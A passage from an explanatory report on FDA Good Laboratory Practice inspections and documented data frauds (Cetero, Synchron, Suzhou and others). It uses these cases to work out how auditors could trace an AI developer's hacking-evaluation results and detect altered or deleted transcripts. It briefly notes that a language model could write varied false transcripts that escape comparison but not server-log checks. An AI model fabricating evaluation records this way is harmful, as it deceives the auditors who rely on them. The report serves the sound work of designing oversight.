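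On the tour, inspectors watch people work and compare what they do with the written procedures. They check a sample of animals against the labels on their cages and the dose groups in the records. They also read the daily logs for animals that the laboratory reported as dead or having visible lumps. When staff go to the archive for a study's data, an inspector tries to go with them to see whether the records are there and how easily staff can find them. Inspectors also look for material that has been out of the archive for a long time or without explanation.

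Inspectors may also compare the amount of test substance in storage with the amount that should be left according to the records. Too much will remain if technicians skipped doses, and too little may remain if they dosed an extra group of animals that the report omits. Someone who falsified the dosing sheets would also have to adjust the stock to match.

Inspectors ask who designed and tested the laboratory's computer systems, who runs them and how the laboratory controls changes to them. They confirm that the laboratory has kept old versions of its programs. They treat contractors who work there full-time as employees. They also check that the quality assurance unit is independent and spends enough time on its work. Inspectors do not normally see the unit's findings, so they may ask managers to certify in writing that its inspections take place.

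Inspectors can detect some problems only by being in the laboratory. RAPS's *FDA warns companies for GLP, CGMP and marketing*, an article from a society for regulatory professionals, describes an inspector who, on 21 January 2025, watched laboratory staff fill in records for a toxicity study retroactively. A week later, the same pages might have looked normal. The inspectors also found records that showed one person doing two things at once, a problem they could have discovered from the paperwork alone. The company told the FDA that it would stop this kind of testing for at least three years.

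### From the report back to the raw data

The FDA has also audited studies for the EPA. Its instructions for those audits (FDA, 2000) required inspectors to find out whether the laboratory followed the protocol, whether any deviations may have made the results unreliable, and whether the report fully and accurately describes what happened. The FDA's current program has inspectors make three comparisons.

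Inspectors first compare the final report with the protocol and its amendments. They check details such as the number, age and weight of the animals, and how technicians mixed and gave the doses and handled dying animals. They also check that the laboratory calibrated its equipment before, during and after the study, and that the report discusses any malfunction that affected the results.

Inspectors next compare the report with the raw data. They take "representative samples" of the records on body weight, food, doses, blood tests and dissections. They also follow a number of individual animals from the day they arrived until a pathologist examined their tissues, starting with the untreated and highest-dose groups. If a technician felt a lump on a rat's left side in month 14, the dissection record should mention it, and so should the pathologist's report on the slides. Inspectors also look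 for illogical trends and unexplained unusual values, and check that interim reports agree with the final one.

In the third comparison, inspectors take a sample of the archived slides and tissues and check that their number and labels match the report.

The second comparison exposed errors in a rat study at a research centre in Saint Paul, Minnesota, which the FDA inspected in March 2025. The final report left out the deaths of two male rats during the study, gave the wrong date for a third rat's death, and assigned two abnormal findings to the wrong dose groups. In its warning letter, *HealthPartners Neuroscience Center Research and Innovation* (2026), the FDA faulted the quality assurance unit for missing these errors but did not accuse anyone of hiding the deaths. The centre corrected the report within months, but the letter came 14 months after the inspection.

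A report can also agree with raw data that are false. At the Suzhou laboratory, the FDA found that someone had photocopied six pages of data, including the technicians' signatures, and reused them across nine guinea pig studies under four study directors. An inspector who audited just one of those studies might have found a signed record for every result. To detect the copying, the inspector would have had to compare the studies with one another. For AI evaluations, a program could search every transcript for repeated passages, which takes far less time than comparing paper by eye.

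The FDA does not define how large a "representative" sample should be. Inspectors who write a short summary report must say how much they looked at, such as how many animals they followed or what percentage of the slides they checked. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether "no problems found" is based on five animals or fifty.

### What inspectors may demand to see

In 1976 the FDA could not make IBT provide a list of its studies. Its powers have been much clearer since December 2022, when Congress added section 704(a)(5) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, Title 21). The section lets inspectors enter the sites of sponsors, their contractors and anyone else who has conducted a study it covers. They may see all records related to the study, including records of how it was conducted and analysed. Congress called this a clarification and said nobody should infer that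 the FDA had lacked such powers before.

Inspectors may copy the records, and the laboratory must also give them access to any electronic system that holds, processes, analyses or transfers those records. In its December 2025 guidance, the FDA told laboratories to have this access ready when inspectors arrive, and said its staff can view audit trails. For an AI evaluation, an inspector would need to see the database of scores and its history, because an exported file might contain only the final version.

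The law also requires inspections to take place at reasonable times and in a reasonable manner, and existing protections for trade secrets and confidential business information still apply. An inspector can therefore read a company's secrets but has no right to publish them. The same limit would matter to an AI developer whose transcripts contain working methods for breaking into computers.

Section 704(a)(5) covers animal studies that someone has submitted to the FDA. The GLP rule's own access provision, reproduced in GPO's *Inspection of a testing facility*, covers the records of every study within the rule's scope, including any that a sponsor finished and then decided not to submit.

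If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. The FDA treats a partial refusal, such as withholding the master schedule or its code key, as a refusal of the whole inspection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1978), the sponsor must still submit the study's results if another rule requires them, so a laboratory cannot keep unfavorable results from the FDA by refusing an inspection. This penalty works because the sponsor needs the FDA's approval. An AI developer that can release a model without anyone's approval would lose nothing comparable by refusing.

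If inspectors find suspicious records that they cannot review or copy immediately, they may put an official seal on them. With electronic records, an auditor could take a complete copy and calculate its hash, which could be used to detect any later change to the copy.

The FDA can also examine records without a visit. *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (FDA, 2025) explains that the agency may require a laboratory to send records before an inspection or instead of one. It may, for example, allow 15 days, or 30 if the records need translation, and the laboratory pays the cost. Refusing such a request may break the law. Video tours and other live remote sessions are voluntary, though the FDA may respond to a refusal by inspecting in person.

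A remote assessment would suit AI evaluations, since nearly all their records are electronic. An auditor could do much of the work with read-only access to the developer's database. But the auditor would see only the systems that the developer had connected, and could not ask an engineer in person about, say, a folder called "old runs".

### After the visit

At the closing meeting, the inspectors may hand over a Form 483, a list of the objectionable conditions they observed. They leave out minor, isolated mistakes that had no effect on the data. They also leave out problems that the laboratory had already found and corrected through its own procedures, which rewards laboratories for finding their own errors. The laboratory does not have to reply, but if it replies within 15 business days, the FDA will generally consider the reply before deciding what to do.

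The FDA then gives the inspection one of three classifications, which it publishes:

- *No action indicated* means that the inspectors found nothing objectionable, or nothing that justifies further action.
- *Voluntary action indicated* means that they found objectionable conditions, but that the FDA is leaving the laboratory to correct them.
- *Official action indicated* means that the FDA will recommend regulatory or administrative action.

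Official action often starts with a warning letter. The FDA may also inspect again, require a third party to validate a study, reject the study, go to court, or withhold or revoke permission to sell a product.

The FDA may reject a laboratory's data even if the laboratory has a good classification. *Notification of Interested Parties* (2025), from the agency's veterinary centre, explains why. If some animals fall ill during a study and the staff follow the protocol and report the illness, the inspectors may have no complaint, but the scientists reviewing the application may still decide that the illness has made the results useless. Reviewers, not inspectors, also deal with poor study design.

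Since 1978 the FDA has had three options when a study breaks the GLP rules: accept the study because the violation did not affect its validity, ask whoever submitted it to validate it, or reject it. Even a study that broke the rules may contain valid evidence of a hazard, as Gross argued about Searle's Aldactone study. Similarly, if one surviving transcript from a badly recorded hacking test shows the model breaking into the network, the model can do it, whatever happened to the other records.

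Outsiders can look up the laboratory's classification, but confidentiality rules prevent the FDA from revealing whether an application included the questionable data or whether the agency accepted those data. A doctor could therefore read that a laboratory had falsified its records without learning which products relied on them.

The most severe penalty for a laboratory, short of prosecution, is disqualification. The FDA's *Disqualification* requires the commissioner to find that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that lesser measures have failed or probably would. The laboratory may ask for a hearing first. The FDA will not consider new studies from a disqualified laboratory in support of an application until it reinstates the laboratory. It may also presume that the laboratory's older studies are unacceptable, leaving each sponsor to show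 that its own study was unaffected. If the approval of a product already on sale depended on a study that the FDA now rejects, the agency may use the loss of that study as grounds for withdrawing the approval.

### Tracing the 12 successes

The hypothetical developer's figure was 12 break-ins in 200 attempts, against a limit of 10 percent. An inspector could trace that figure backwards in much the same way as a tumour count.

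The inspector would start with the signed final report and confirm that it gives the same figure as the system card, for the same checkpoint. The protocol should show that the developer planned 200 attempts and defined success before testing began. The inspector would then check that the table of scores has 200 rows, with 12 marked as successes, and that its audit trail shows whether anyone changed a score afterwards. If someone changed three successes to failures the day before publication, the inspector would read those transcripts first.

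Each row should lead to a complete transcript. The inspector might read all 12 successes, but the reported failures need more attention, because a mistake that made the model look safer would be among them. The inspector can also check a transcript against the model server's log of the requests it received and the simulated network's logs of who connected to each computer and which files they opened.

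Suppose the transcript of attempt 87 ends with the model giving up, but the network log records the model opening the secret file two minutes earlier. Someone might have altered the transcript, or the software that saved it might have had a fault. Either way, the inspector would have found a successful attempt that the developer had counted as a failure.

### How many transcripts to check

Now suppose that someone altered 10 of the 200 transcripts, and that the inspector picks 30 at random. The inspector compares each one with an independent original, such as a copy that the server saved where the testing team could not edit it. The chance that one particular altered transcript escapes the sample is 170 in 200. If it does, the chance that a second one also escapes is 169 in 199, and so on for all ten:

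170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.19

The inspector therefore has about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one alteration. The chance depends heavily on how many transcripts someone altered:

| Altered transcripts among 200 | Chance of finding at least one if the inspector checks 30 | If 60 | If 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 39% | 66% | 88% |
| 8 | 73% | 95% | over 99% |
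| 10 | 81% | 97% | over 99% |

If the model had really succeeded 20 times, it would have reached the 10 percent limit, and someone could have hidden this by recording eight successes as failures. An inspector who checked 30 transcripts would miss all eight about a quarter of the time.

These figures hold only if nobody can predict which transcripts the inspector will choose. They also assume the inspector recognises every altered transcript in the sample, which is why the independent originals matter. An inspector who had only the developer's copies, and could spot half of the alterations by reading them, would have about a 55 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten altered transcripts, instead of 81 percent.

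FDA inspectors have to sample because comparing paper records takes so long. A program could compare all 200 transcripts with independent copies in seconds and find every alteration. People would still need to sample for checks that require judgement. For example, if the automatic grader had missed 6 real successes among the 188 reported failures, someone who carefully read 30 randomly chosen failures would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the 6.

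### Runs that someone deleted

An inspector cannot detect a deleted transcript by sampling the ones that remain, because the deleted transcript cannot be in the sample. Suppose the developer started 230 attempts, and someone deleted 30 transcripts and every mention of them in the report. Even if the inspector checked all 200 remaining transcripts, each would match its original.

The inspector has to work in the other direction, starting with a record of what ran and asking for the transcript of each run. If the log of the program that launches the attempts lists 230 starts, the inspector can find the gap by comparing that number with the number of transcripts. Even if the inspector asked for the transcripts of only 30 starts picked at random, the chance of finding at least one transcript missing would be about 99 percent.

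Several other records could reveal the same gap:

- The model's server may have logged requests from attempts that are missing from the report.
- The simulated network may have started a fresh copy of itself for each attempt.
- The storage system may have logged the deletions, or a backup may still hold the files.
- The attempts may have consecutive numbers, with some missing.
- The bill for computing time may be too high for 200 attempts.

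If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company's bill is especially useful because the testing team cannot edit that company's copy. The bill serves the same purpose as the leftover drug in a laboratory's storeroom. But a few crashed runs might add too little to the bill for anyone to notice, and many companies delete detailed server logs after a few weeks, so an auditor would need the developer to preserve the logs from the first attempt onwards. Someone could also run the test on a different account, so the auditor would have to ask for the logs of every account with access to the model.

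Laboratories lose or discard original results too. When it tested whether devices cause fever in rabbits, the Suzhou laboratory kept only numbers that staff had copied by hand from a machine, not the machine's electronic data. The paper record would not have shown whether someone had repeated a test until the result was acceptable. *FDA Warning Letter* (2026), an article about a contract testing laboratory in India, describes a cruder case, which seems to have come under manufacturing rules rather than GLP. An inspector found two garbage bags of torn-up records, including chemical analysis results. The official file for one study contained only handwritten values. The inspector could not have found the torn pages by sampling that file, however large the sample.

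Logs may prove that a run took place without showing how it ended. Without the 30 missing transcripts, the inspector can still calculate the range of possible success rates. The model succeeded in 12 of 230 attempts (5 percent) if all the missing attempts failed, and in 42 of 230 (18 percent) if they all succeeded. The developer's 10 percent limit falls within that range, so the inspector could not say whether the model needed stronger safeguards unless someone recovered the transcripts or ran the test again.

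## What inspection statistics and exposed frauds show

In fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024, the FDA classified 1,076 inspections of research. Most concerned trials on patients, and only 44 were GLP inspections. According to the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, half of the 44 ended with no action indicated, half with voluntary action and none with official action, the category for the most serious findings. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, the FDA classified 155 GLP inspections and indicated official action in 10. The table adds three earlier years from the FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2023 Metrics*.

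| Fiscal year | No action | Voluntary action | Official action | Share with official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 2018 | 31 | 19 | 7 | 12% |
| 2019 | 29 | 22 | 11 | 18% |
| 2020 | 20 | 9 | 4 | 12% |
| 2021 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 21 | 9 | 3 | 9% |
| 2023 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 10% |
| 2024 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 0% |

The 2024 figures count inspections by the date the FDA classified them, which may fall in a later fiscal year than the visit. The FDA paused routine visits during the COVID-19 pandemic, which explains much of the drop in 2021. It partly made up for this with remote assessments, including nine of GLP laboratories that year.

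The common GLP faults in fiscal 2024 were mostly routine, such as missing written procedures, poorly calibrated equipment and unauthorised deviations. Inspectors also faulted quality assurance units for failing to notice those deviations. Another common fault, at laboratories that measure drugs in volunteers' blood, was rejecting data from some test runs without justification, which would matter in AI testing.

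The FDA classified 73 GLP inspections in fiscal 2023 and 2024 combined. Its target is to inspect each GLP laboratory routinely every two years, which it could have met only if there were about 73 laboratories or fewer.

The FDA cut its staff in 2025, but the total number of research inspections does not seem to have collapsed. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports over 1,000 in the part of fiscal 2025 it covers, but gives no separate figure for GLP. It also states that all ten research warning letters of 2025 went to doctors running trials, which overlooks the June 2025 GLP letter to the laboratory in Suzhou. *One Year Later, FDA Reorg Drives Faster Warning Letters* (Sutter, 2025) reported that the agency was sending warning letters faster after a reorganisation in October 2024. The number of inspections and the speed of the letters would not show whether inspectors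 had less time to read the records.

### What a low rate can mean

A low rate of official action may mean that laboratories behave well, though perhaps only because they expect inspections, in which case misconduct would rise if the FDA stopped inspecting. It may also mean that inspectors miss a great deal. Among 100 laboratories, for example, the FDA would report five cases if 5 falsified data and inspectors caught them all, or if 50 did and inspectors caught a tenth of them.

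The rate also depends on how the agency classifies what its inspectors find. Between fiscal 2020 and 2023, it indicated official action in 10 of 111 GLP inspections, or 9 percent. In 2024, it did so in none of 44. The chance of that would have been under 2 percent at the earlier rate, so the drop is probably not just chance. Laboratories may have improved, or the FDA may have visited different ones. But the share with voluntary action, the middle category, rose from 29 to 50 percent at the same time, so the agency may also have become more willing to put serious cases there.

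Inspections that officials chose by risk also cannot show how common fraud is. Suppose 10 of 200 laboratories falsify data. A regulator inspects 40 laboratories, including 6 of the 10 because it follows up complaints. If it catches 3, the published rate is 7.5 percent, although the true rate is 5 percent. Without complaints, the regulator might have inspected the laboratories with the most important studies, included only one of the 10, missed the fraud there, and reported a rate of zero.

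To estimate the true rate of fraud, a regulator would have to choose some inspections at random and know how often its inspectors miss fraud. In the early 2000s, the inspection database at the FDA's device centre included a code for "probability sampling" as a reason for an inspection. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so an auditor would do better to randomly sample their evaluations than the companies themselves.

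### How many sites inspectors reach

The best-known estimate of how much the FDA inspects is for clinical trials. It comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a review Congress requested after news articles criticised the agency's oversight. The review covers fiscal years 2000 to 2005 and excludes laboratory inspections.

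The reviewers first had to estimate the number of trial sites, because the FDA had no list of trials. The FDA had received 15,268 applications to test new drugs and devices on people. The reviewers drew a random sample from a public registry of trials, and the 107 trials that remained after exclusions had an average of 23 sites each. Multiplying the two figures gives about 350,000 sites. The reviewers counted 2,855 inspections that involved a visit to a trial site, so inspectors had reached just under 1 percent of sites.

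The estimate is rough. The sample's margin of error runs from 15 to 31 sites per trial, though even 15 would put the share only slightly above 1 percent. The calculation also treats each application as one trial, but some cover several, which would make the share smaller. However, three-quarters of the FDA's visits were surveillance inspections, which generally checked the data behind applications to sell a product. Inspectors therefore probably saw well over 1 percent of the sites whose data helped to decide an approval.

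The review also shows that the FDA often changed its inspectors' recommendations. After each visit, inspectors recommended a classification, and the FDA centre responsible for the product made the final decision. The drug centre changed 133 of the inspectors' 195 recommendations of official action, or 68 percent, while the device centre changed 62 of 271, or 23 percent. Most of the changed recommendations became voluntary action, usually because the centre and the FDA's lawyers considered the violations too minor for a warning letter or because the people inspected had promised to correct them. The drug centre also revised 26 percent of the recommendations that no action was needed. Two parts of the same agency could therefore classify the same conduct differently, which is another reason to be careful with the zero for 2024.

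The FDA rarely checked whether promised improvements had been made. The device centre made 36 follow-up inspections for 1,048 inspections that had found violations, or about 3 for every 100. The other two centres did not track whether they made follow-up inspections. The FDA accepted most of the reviewers' recommendations but said that the most important protection for patients is its review of a trial's plan before the trial begins.

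Three years later, the Inspector General looked at trials outside the United States. Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* (2010) reports that the FDA had inspected less than 1 percent of the foreign sites, although 78 percent of the participants in trials behind the applications approved in 2008 were abroad. It also reports that inspectors had never visited the sites in seven Latin American countries, which accounted for about 40,000 participants.

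### Findings that readers never see

Even when the FDA discovers misconduct, people who rely on the results may not hear of it. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the journalism professor Seife (2015) checked whether medical journals mentioned what inspectors had found. He collected FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 on 421 inspections that ended with official action. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the agency had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101. He linked 57 published trials to specific violations, and in 22 of those the FDA had cited researchers for false information.

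The 57 trials had produced 78 journal articles, and only 3 mentioned the problems. Two readers checked every article independently and mostly agreed. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so timing does not explain the omissions. Seife found no later corrections or retractions, and four years later he still knew of no retractions or warnings to readers, according to The Rheumatologist, a medical magazine.

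Some of the omissions were serious. In one trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the FDA gave its worst classification to 8 of the 16 sites it inspected and considered the whole trial unreliable. The journal articles did not mention this. In a trial of another blood thinner, apixaban, a site in China had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the claim that the drug significantly reduced deaths no longer held. In a cancer trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's failing kidneys and liver, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, but none of the articles about the trial mentioned the falsification or the death.

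These 57 trials are not a fair sample of medical research. Seife could include only trials that the FDA had inspected, found seriously at fault and failed to redact, so his study cannot show how often trials contain fraud. A bad site may have little effect on a trial with hundreds of sites, and the FDA typically excludes such a site's data from its own assessment. But doctors go on reading the published article, which still includes the data. An AI auditor could leave readers in the same position if it told the developer that a score was wrong but the old system card stayed online.

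### Two frauds that insiders exposed

Craven Laboratories, in Texas, measured how much pesticide remained on food, and the EPA used the results to set safe limits. In the summer of 1990, a whistleblower reported that staff were using "tricks" to falsify tests for as many as 20 pesticides in more than 50 common foods, according to the Department of Justice's *Laboratories' Owner Sentenced to Prison for Falsifying Pesticide Tests* (1994). The EPA's GLP standards did not cover such tests until the amendments of August 1989, so they could have applied to little more than the last year of the fraud.

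Don Craven, the owner, received five years in prison, and his company was fined about $15.5 million. Fourteen other employees pleaded guilty. The government credits one informant with starting the investigation. The Department of Justice treated the pesticide companies, including Monsanto, BASF and DuPont, as victims and put their losses at about $15 million. The EPA replaced some of the studies, was still replacing others in 1994, and said the food supply was not compromised.

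Cetero Research, a contract laboratory in Houston, measured drugs in volunteers' blood. Much of its work tested *bioequivalence*, or whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in about the same amount and at about the same speed as the original. Bioequivalence tests on people come under separate rules from GLP, although journalists described Cetero's misconduct as a breach of GLP.

Cashton Briscoe operated one of Cetero's measuring machines. Each run on such a machine includes control samples with a known amount of drug. If the machine measures the controls incorrectly, the chemist has to stop, record the failure, recalibrate and start again. But Cetero paid its chemists per completed run, and some doubled or tripled their income with extra runs. Briscoe suspected that colleagues were reusing good control readings from one run in another. He had photographs, copies of altered documents,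 and information about a separate filing system where failed runs could be hidden from inspectors, according to a ProPublica investigation published in Scientific American as *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*.

Briscoe told the company about the false entries in April 2009 and called the FDA in June, but then stopped talking to the agency. Days later, Cetero informed the FDA that an employee had made allegations. Cetero Research (2011) stressed that the company had discovered the false entries and reported them voluntarily. That is true but incomplete, because Briscoe had reported them first.

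The best evidence against Cetero came from its building's electronic key system. Staff who prepared blood samples had to write down when they did so, and the key system recorded when they came in. In its list of objectionable conditions, FDA (2010) noted at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009 in which the person had arrived after the recorded start of the work. *FDA says Cetero faked docs, manipulated samples at lab* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2011) reports Cetero's explanation that employees had falsified the times to earn extra pay for weekends and holidays. If that were true, the drug measurements might still be right even though the times were false, but the FDA did not accept the explanation.

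Inspectors also found a folder of "prep" runs. The laboratory had no written procedure for them, and staff had not entered them in the machine's log book. An employee alleged that chemists used these runs to "fix" results until they passed, and only then put data in the official study folder. An AI developer could use pilot runs in the same way.

Patrick Stone, the FDA's lead inspector, had visited the laboratory many times in the previous decade. Other laboratories gave him piles of paper about failed tests and adjustments, but Cetero's files were unusually clean and often had gaps that the company filled when he asked. Stone later said that inspectors should have wondered why. He had seen the warning signs but recognised them only after talking to Briscoe.

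The consequences for the drugs were modest and slow. About 100 drugs, 81 generics among them, had won approval based at least partly on tests from Houston. The FDA could not tell from its own files which applications depended on these tests, so it had to ask the manufacturers. In 2011 it called the data from April 2005 to June 2010 unreliable. In 2012 it required companies to repeat or reanalyse tests from the first three years of that period, and asked for an independent audit of tests from the next year and a half. A year later, the FDA had received submissions for 53 drugs and finished reviewing 21.

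The FDA took none of the drugs off the market and refused to name them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) withdrew seven. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, said the risk to patients was low and that repeating tests on volunteers carries its own risks. The FDA found no discrepancy in the drugs it had finished reviewing. Cetero's former lawyer said six people had committed the fraud and nobody had shown any result to be wrong. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, answered that the FDA might be right, but outsiders could not judge because the agency kept its reasoning secret.

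### Fraud that showed in the numbers

The FDA uncovered its case against Synchron Research Services, in Ahmedabad, India, mainly by examining the results. In November 2019, inspectors looked at a study that compared a generic drug with the original in 72 volunteers. To pass such a test, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two drugs has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The inspectors asked Synchron to calculate the ratio separately for the first 41 volunteers and the other 31. These are the results for the highest concentration of the drug in the blood:

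| Volunteers | Generic drug ÷ original | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–41 | 1.36 | 1.16–1.59 | Fail |
| 42–72 | 0.74 | 0.61–0.89 | Fail |
| All 72 | 1.04 | 0.90–1.19 | Pass |

The generic seemed much too strong in the first group and much too weak in the second, and the two errors cancelled out. Inspectors then compared graphs of each volunteer's drug level over time and found 16 pairs of volunteers with almost identical curves. Each pair had one volunteer from each group. If the resemblances had been accidental, only about half the pairs should have crossed the two groups, and the chance that all 16 would do so is less than 1 in 50,000.

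The FDA concluded that the pattern pointed to substituted samples. Relabelling the first group's blood as the second group's, with the two drugs swapped, would turn a ratio of 1.36 into its inverse, 0.74, which is close to the second group's result. But such a swap may not be the whole explanation, because some of the matching pairs had taken the drugs in the same order, and 16 pairs cover only about half of the second group.

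Inspectors also found a loose notebook that listed 14 of the 16 pairs. Synchron said the employee in charge of the freezers had used it to track which pre-dose samples needed retesting. The study's records contradicted this. Samples from 66 volunteers had needed retesting, but the notebook listed only 28 volunteers, and the employee had never fetched such samples for 13 of them.

Synchron argued that levels of this drug naturally vary a lot within the same person. The FDA replied that such variation should appear throughout the study and should make matching curves less likely. It had also looked at other firms' studies of some of the same drugs and found no similar split. The agency agreed that Synchron's study records were complete, but said that completeness had never been its concern.

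The FDA found similar patterns in six more Synchron studies. It also inspected Panexcell Clinical Lab, near Mumbai, in November 2019 and reported misconduct that had led to invalid data. In September 2021 it sent letters to both firms and rejected their data. The FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Data Integrity Violations at Panexcell Clinical Lab* gives drug companies 30 days to choose between repeating their studies elsewhere and withdrawing their products. In the meantime, the agency stopped rating the products as substitutes for the originals. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* puts the number of affected applications at more than 100 and perhaps 200. This response was faster and more public than in the Cetero case, and it left the generics on sale while companies repeated the tests. The FDA later did the same with products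 tested by another firm, Synapse, this time following the EMA, according to Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse's Clinical Trials 'Unacceptable'*.

GLP did not prevent the same kind of fraud. In 2024 the FDA criticised two Chinese device-testing laboratories, and in January 2025 its inspectors found photocopied data at another, in Suzhou. The agency then compared the Suzhou laboratory's reports with one another and listed eight kinds of anomaly in a letter of June 2026 (FDA, 2026). Rabbits in studies of different device components had identical tissue findings. Guinea pigs gained weight in nearly straight lines, and their weights matched those in other reports improbably often. In another type of test, every mouse gained weight at every weighing. Handwritten observation sheets were identical from one study to the next.

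The laboratory partly blamed a pathologist who had resigned, and promised better training. It also explained that so many animals had no recorded symptoms because technicians wrote "normal" when they thought a symptom was unrelated to the product. The FDA rejected this practice because a symptom can affect a study's conclusions whatever its cause. AI testers may be similarly tempted to record a model's strange action as normal when it looks like a software fault.

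Seventeen months after the inspection, the FDA concluded that the laboratory had copied results from other studies or created false or otherwise invalid data, and that nobody could be sure of the quality of its data.

### An outside inspection and an undercover film

French inspectors, not the FDA, uncovered fraud at GVK Biosciences, a contract firm in Hyderabad, India, that ran bioequivalence trials under clinical rules. In 2014 they found that staff had falsified volunteers' heart tracings, apparently for at least five years. The tracings were taken to protect the volunteers, not to measure the drugs. The EMA nevertheless decided that it could not trust the trials, reasoning that people who falsify one part of a record may have falsified the rest. In 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines, though it had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients.

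LPT, a contract laboratory in the Hamburg area, ran animal studies under GLP. In October 2019, campaigners released an undercover worker's film of rough treatment of monkeys and dogs at one of its sites. Former employees also alleged that the company had changed study results. The filmed site closed in early 2020. Film can prove how technicians handled an animal, but proving that a tumour count is false still requires checking the records.

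| Laboratory | What was false | Rules | Known duration | What exposed it | Effect on products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craven | Pesticide residue results | EPA's GLP standards, for the last year or so | Until 1990 | An insider | The EPA replaced studies |
| Cetero | Times of work and allegedly test runs | Bioequivalence rules | 2005 to at least 2009 | An insider, then door records | The FDA withdrew none, the EMA seven |
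| GVK | Heart tracings | Clinical rules | At least five years | A French inspection | The EMA recommended about 700 suspensions |
| LPT | Allegedly study results | GLP | Unclear | Undercover film and former staff | Unclear |
| Synchron | Blood samples | Bioequivalence rules | Unclear, at least seven suspect studies | An inspection and statistical analysis | More than 100 applications downgraded, together with Panexcell's |
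| Suzhou laboratory | Animal data | GLP | Unclear, many studies | An inspection and comparison of reports | The FDA no longer trusts its data |

### When records reveal fraud

Inspectors made the most progress when they compared a record with something its author did not control or had not thought about. Cetero's staff could write any time on a form but could not edit the door system's records. Synchron's study files were complete, but the curves in them were too similar.

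Even where record-keeping rules did not prevent the fraud, they gave investigators dates to compare with the door records and individual results to analyse. If Synchron had submitted only the overall ratio of 1.04, nobody could have noticed the matching pairs. When an AI developer publishes only a success rate, outsiders likewise have no individual results to check.

Insiders can reveal what no record contains, such as who told a chemist to repeat a run. But they take a risk by reporting, and the Cetero case shows how fragile such evidence is. Briscoe came forward after years of misconduct and then fell silent, and the FDA did not send its team to Houston until eleven months after his call. By then, the company had hired its own auditor and investigated itself. Evaluation teams at AI companies may be small, so someone who reports a problem anonymously may still be easy to identify.

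Statistical screening does not require anyone to come forward, and a regulator can apply it to every submission without a site visit. It works on data from animals and people because living things vary. AI evaluations need different tests because, with some settings, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so two matching transcripts may be honest. An auditor could run the model again to see how much its answers normally vary, which is impossible with a dead test animal. A language model can also write hundreds of false transcripts that all differ from one another. Comparing transcripts would not expose those, but checking the server's logs might.

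The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the frauds that somebody noticed. Suppose that in 50 of 100 frauds people carelessly copy old data, and in the other 50 they invent new data with realistic variation. If screening catches 40 of the careless frauds and 2 of the skilful ones, 95 percent of the exposed cases will involve copying. A regulator who studied only those cases would conclude that forgers are careless and would look even harder for copies.

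The same bias affects any ranking of detection methods. Insiders exposed Craven and Cetero, but this does not show that insiders catch most frauds. They may catch only the ones that involve many employees. A careful person who falsifies data alone has no witnesses and may never be detected.

A regulator can measure part of what it misses by planting errors. Someone outside the inspection team could take a sound set of evaluation records, change 20 results in different ways, and ask the inspectors to find them. If the inspectors found all the copied transcripts but only a few of the invented ones, the regulator would know which frauds its inspections were likely to miss. This would take a lot of work with paper records and tissue slides, but with AI transcripts it might take an afternoon.

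## Whether well-kept records make results right: comparisons and independent tests

A laboratory can follow every GLP rule and still reach the wrong answer. Compliance is evidence that the laboratory did what it reported, but not that its method could have detected the harm. Even perfect records won't show whether rats of the chosen strain and age, at the chosen dose, would develop tumours from a chemical that causes cancer in people.

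Regulators mostly leave the method to test guidelines, which are agreed written procedures for particular kinds of safety test. A guideline may set the number of animals, the length of dosing and the organs that a pathologist examines. If it omits the organ that a chemical damages, every laboratory that follows it may miss the damage, even if its records are flawless.

### The dispute over bisphenol A

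Bisphenol A (BPA) is a raw material for polycarbonate plastic and for the epoxy resin that lines food cans. Small amounts pass into food, and 93 percent of Americans aged six and over have detectable BPA in their urine, according to *Advancing human health risk assessment* (2019). The chemical weakly imitates the hormone estrogen. Nearly everyone takes in less than about 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day. The dispute is over whether BPA does harm at doses close to that.

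By 2008, scientists had published about 1,000 articles on BPA, and hundreds of them reported harm in animals or effects on cells at low doses. The FDA and EFSA still considered current exposure safe, mainly because a few industry-funded GLP studies had found no such harm. Both agencies said they would use all available data, but *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies* argues that their guidelines restricted them to those few studies.

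Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) argued in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that public health agencies had mistaken careful record-keeping for good science. They said GLP has no requirements for the quality of a study's design, the sensitivity of its measurements or whether its methods are up to date. In university research, by contrast, experts review the plan before a government agency pays for it, other experts review the article, and rival laboratories try to repeat the result.

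Their best argument concerned *positive controls*, in which the laboratory gives some of the animals a substance known to cause the effect. If those animals show no effect, the test has failed, and finding no effect in the animals given BPA doesn't show that BPA is harmless. Two coordinated GLP studies of BPA in mice used diethylstilbestrol, a powerful synthetic estrogen, as the positive control, and it had no effect. According to Myers and colleagues, neither article acknowledged the failure, and an expert panel of the US government's National Toxicology Program (NTP) later rejected both studies as unusable.

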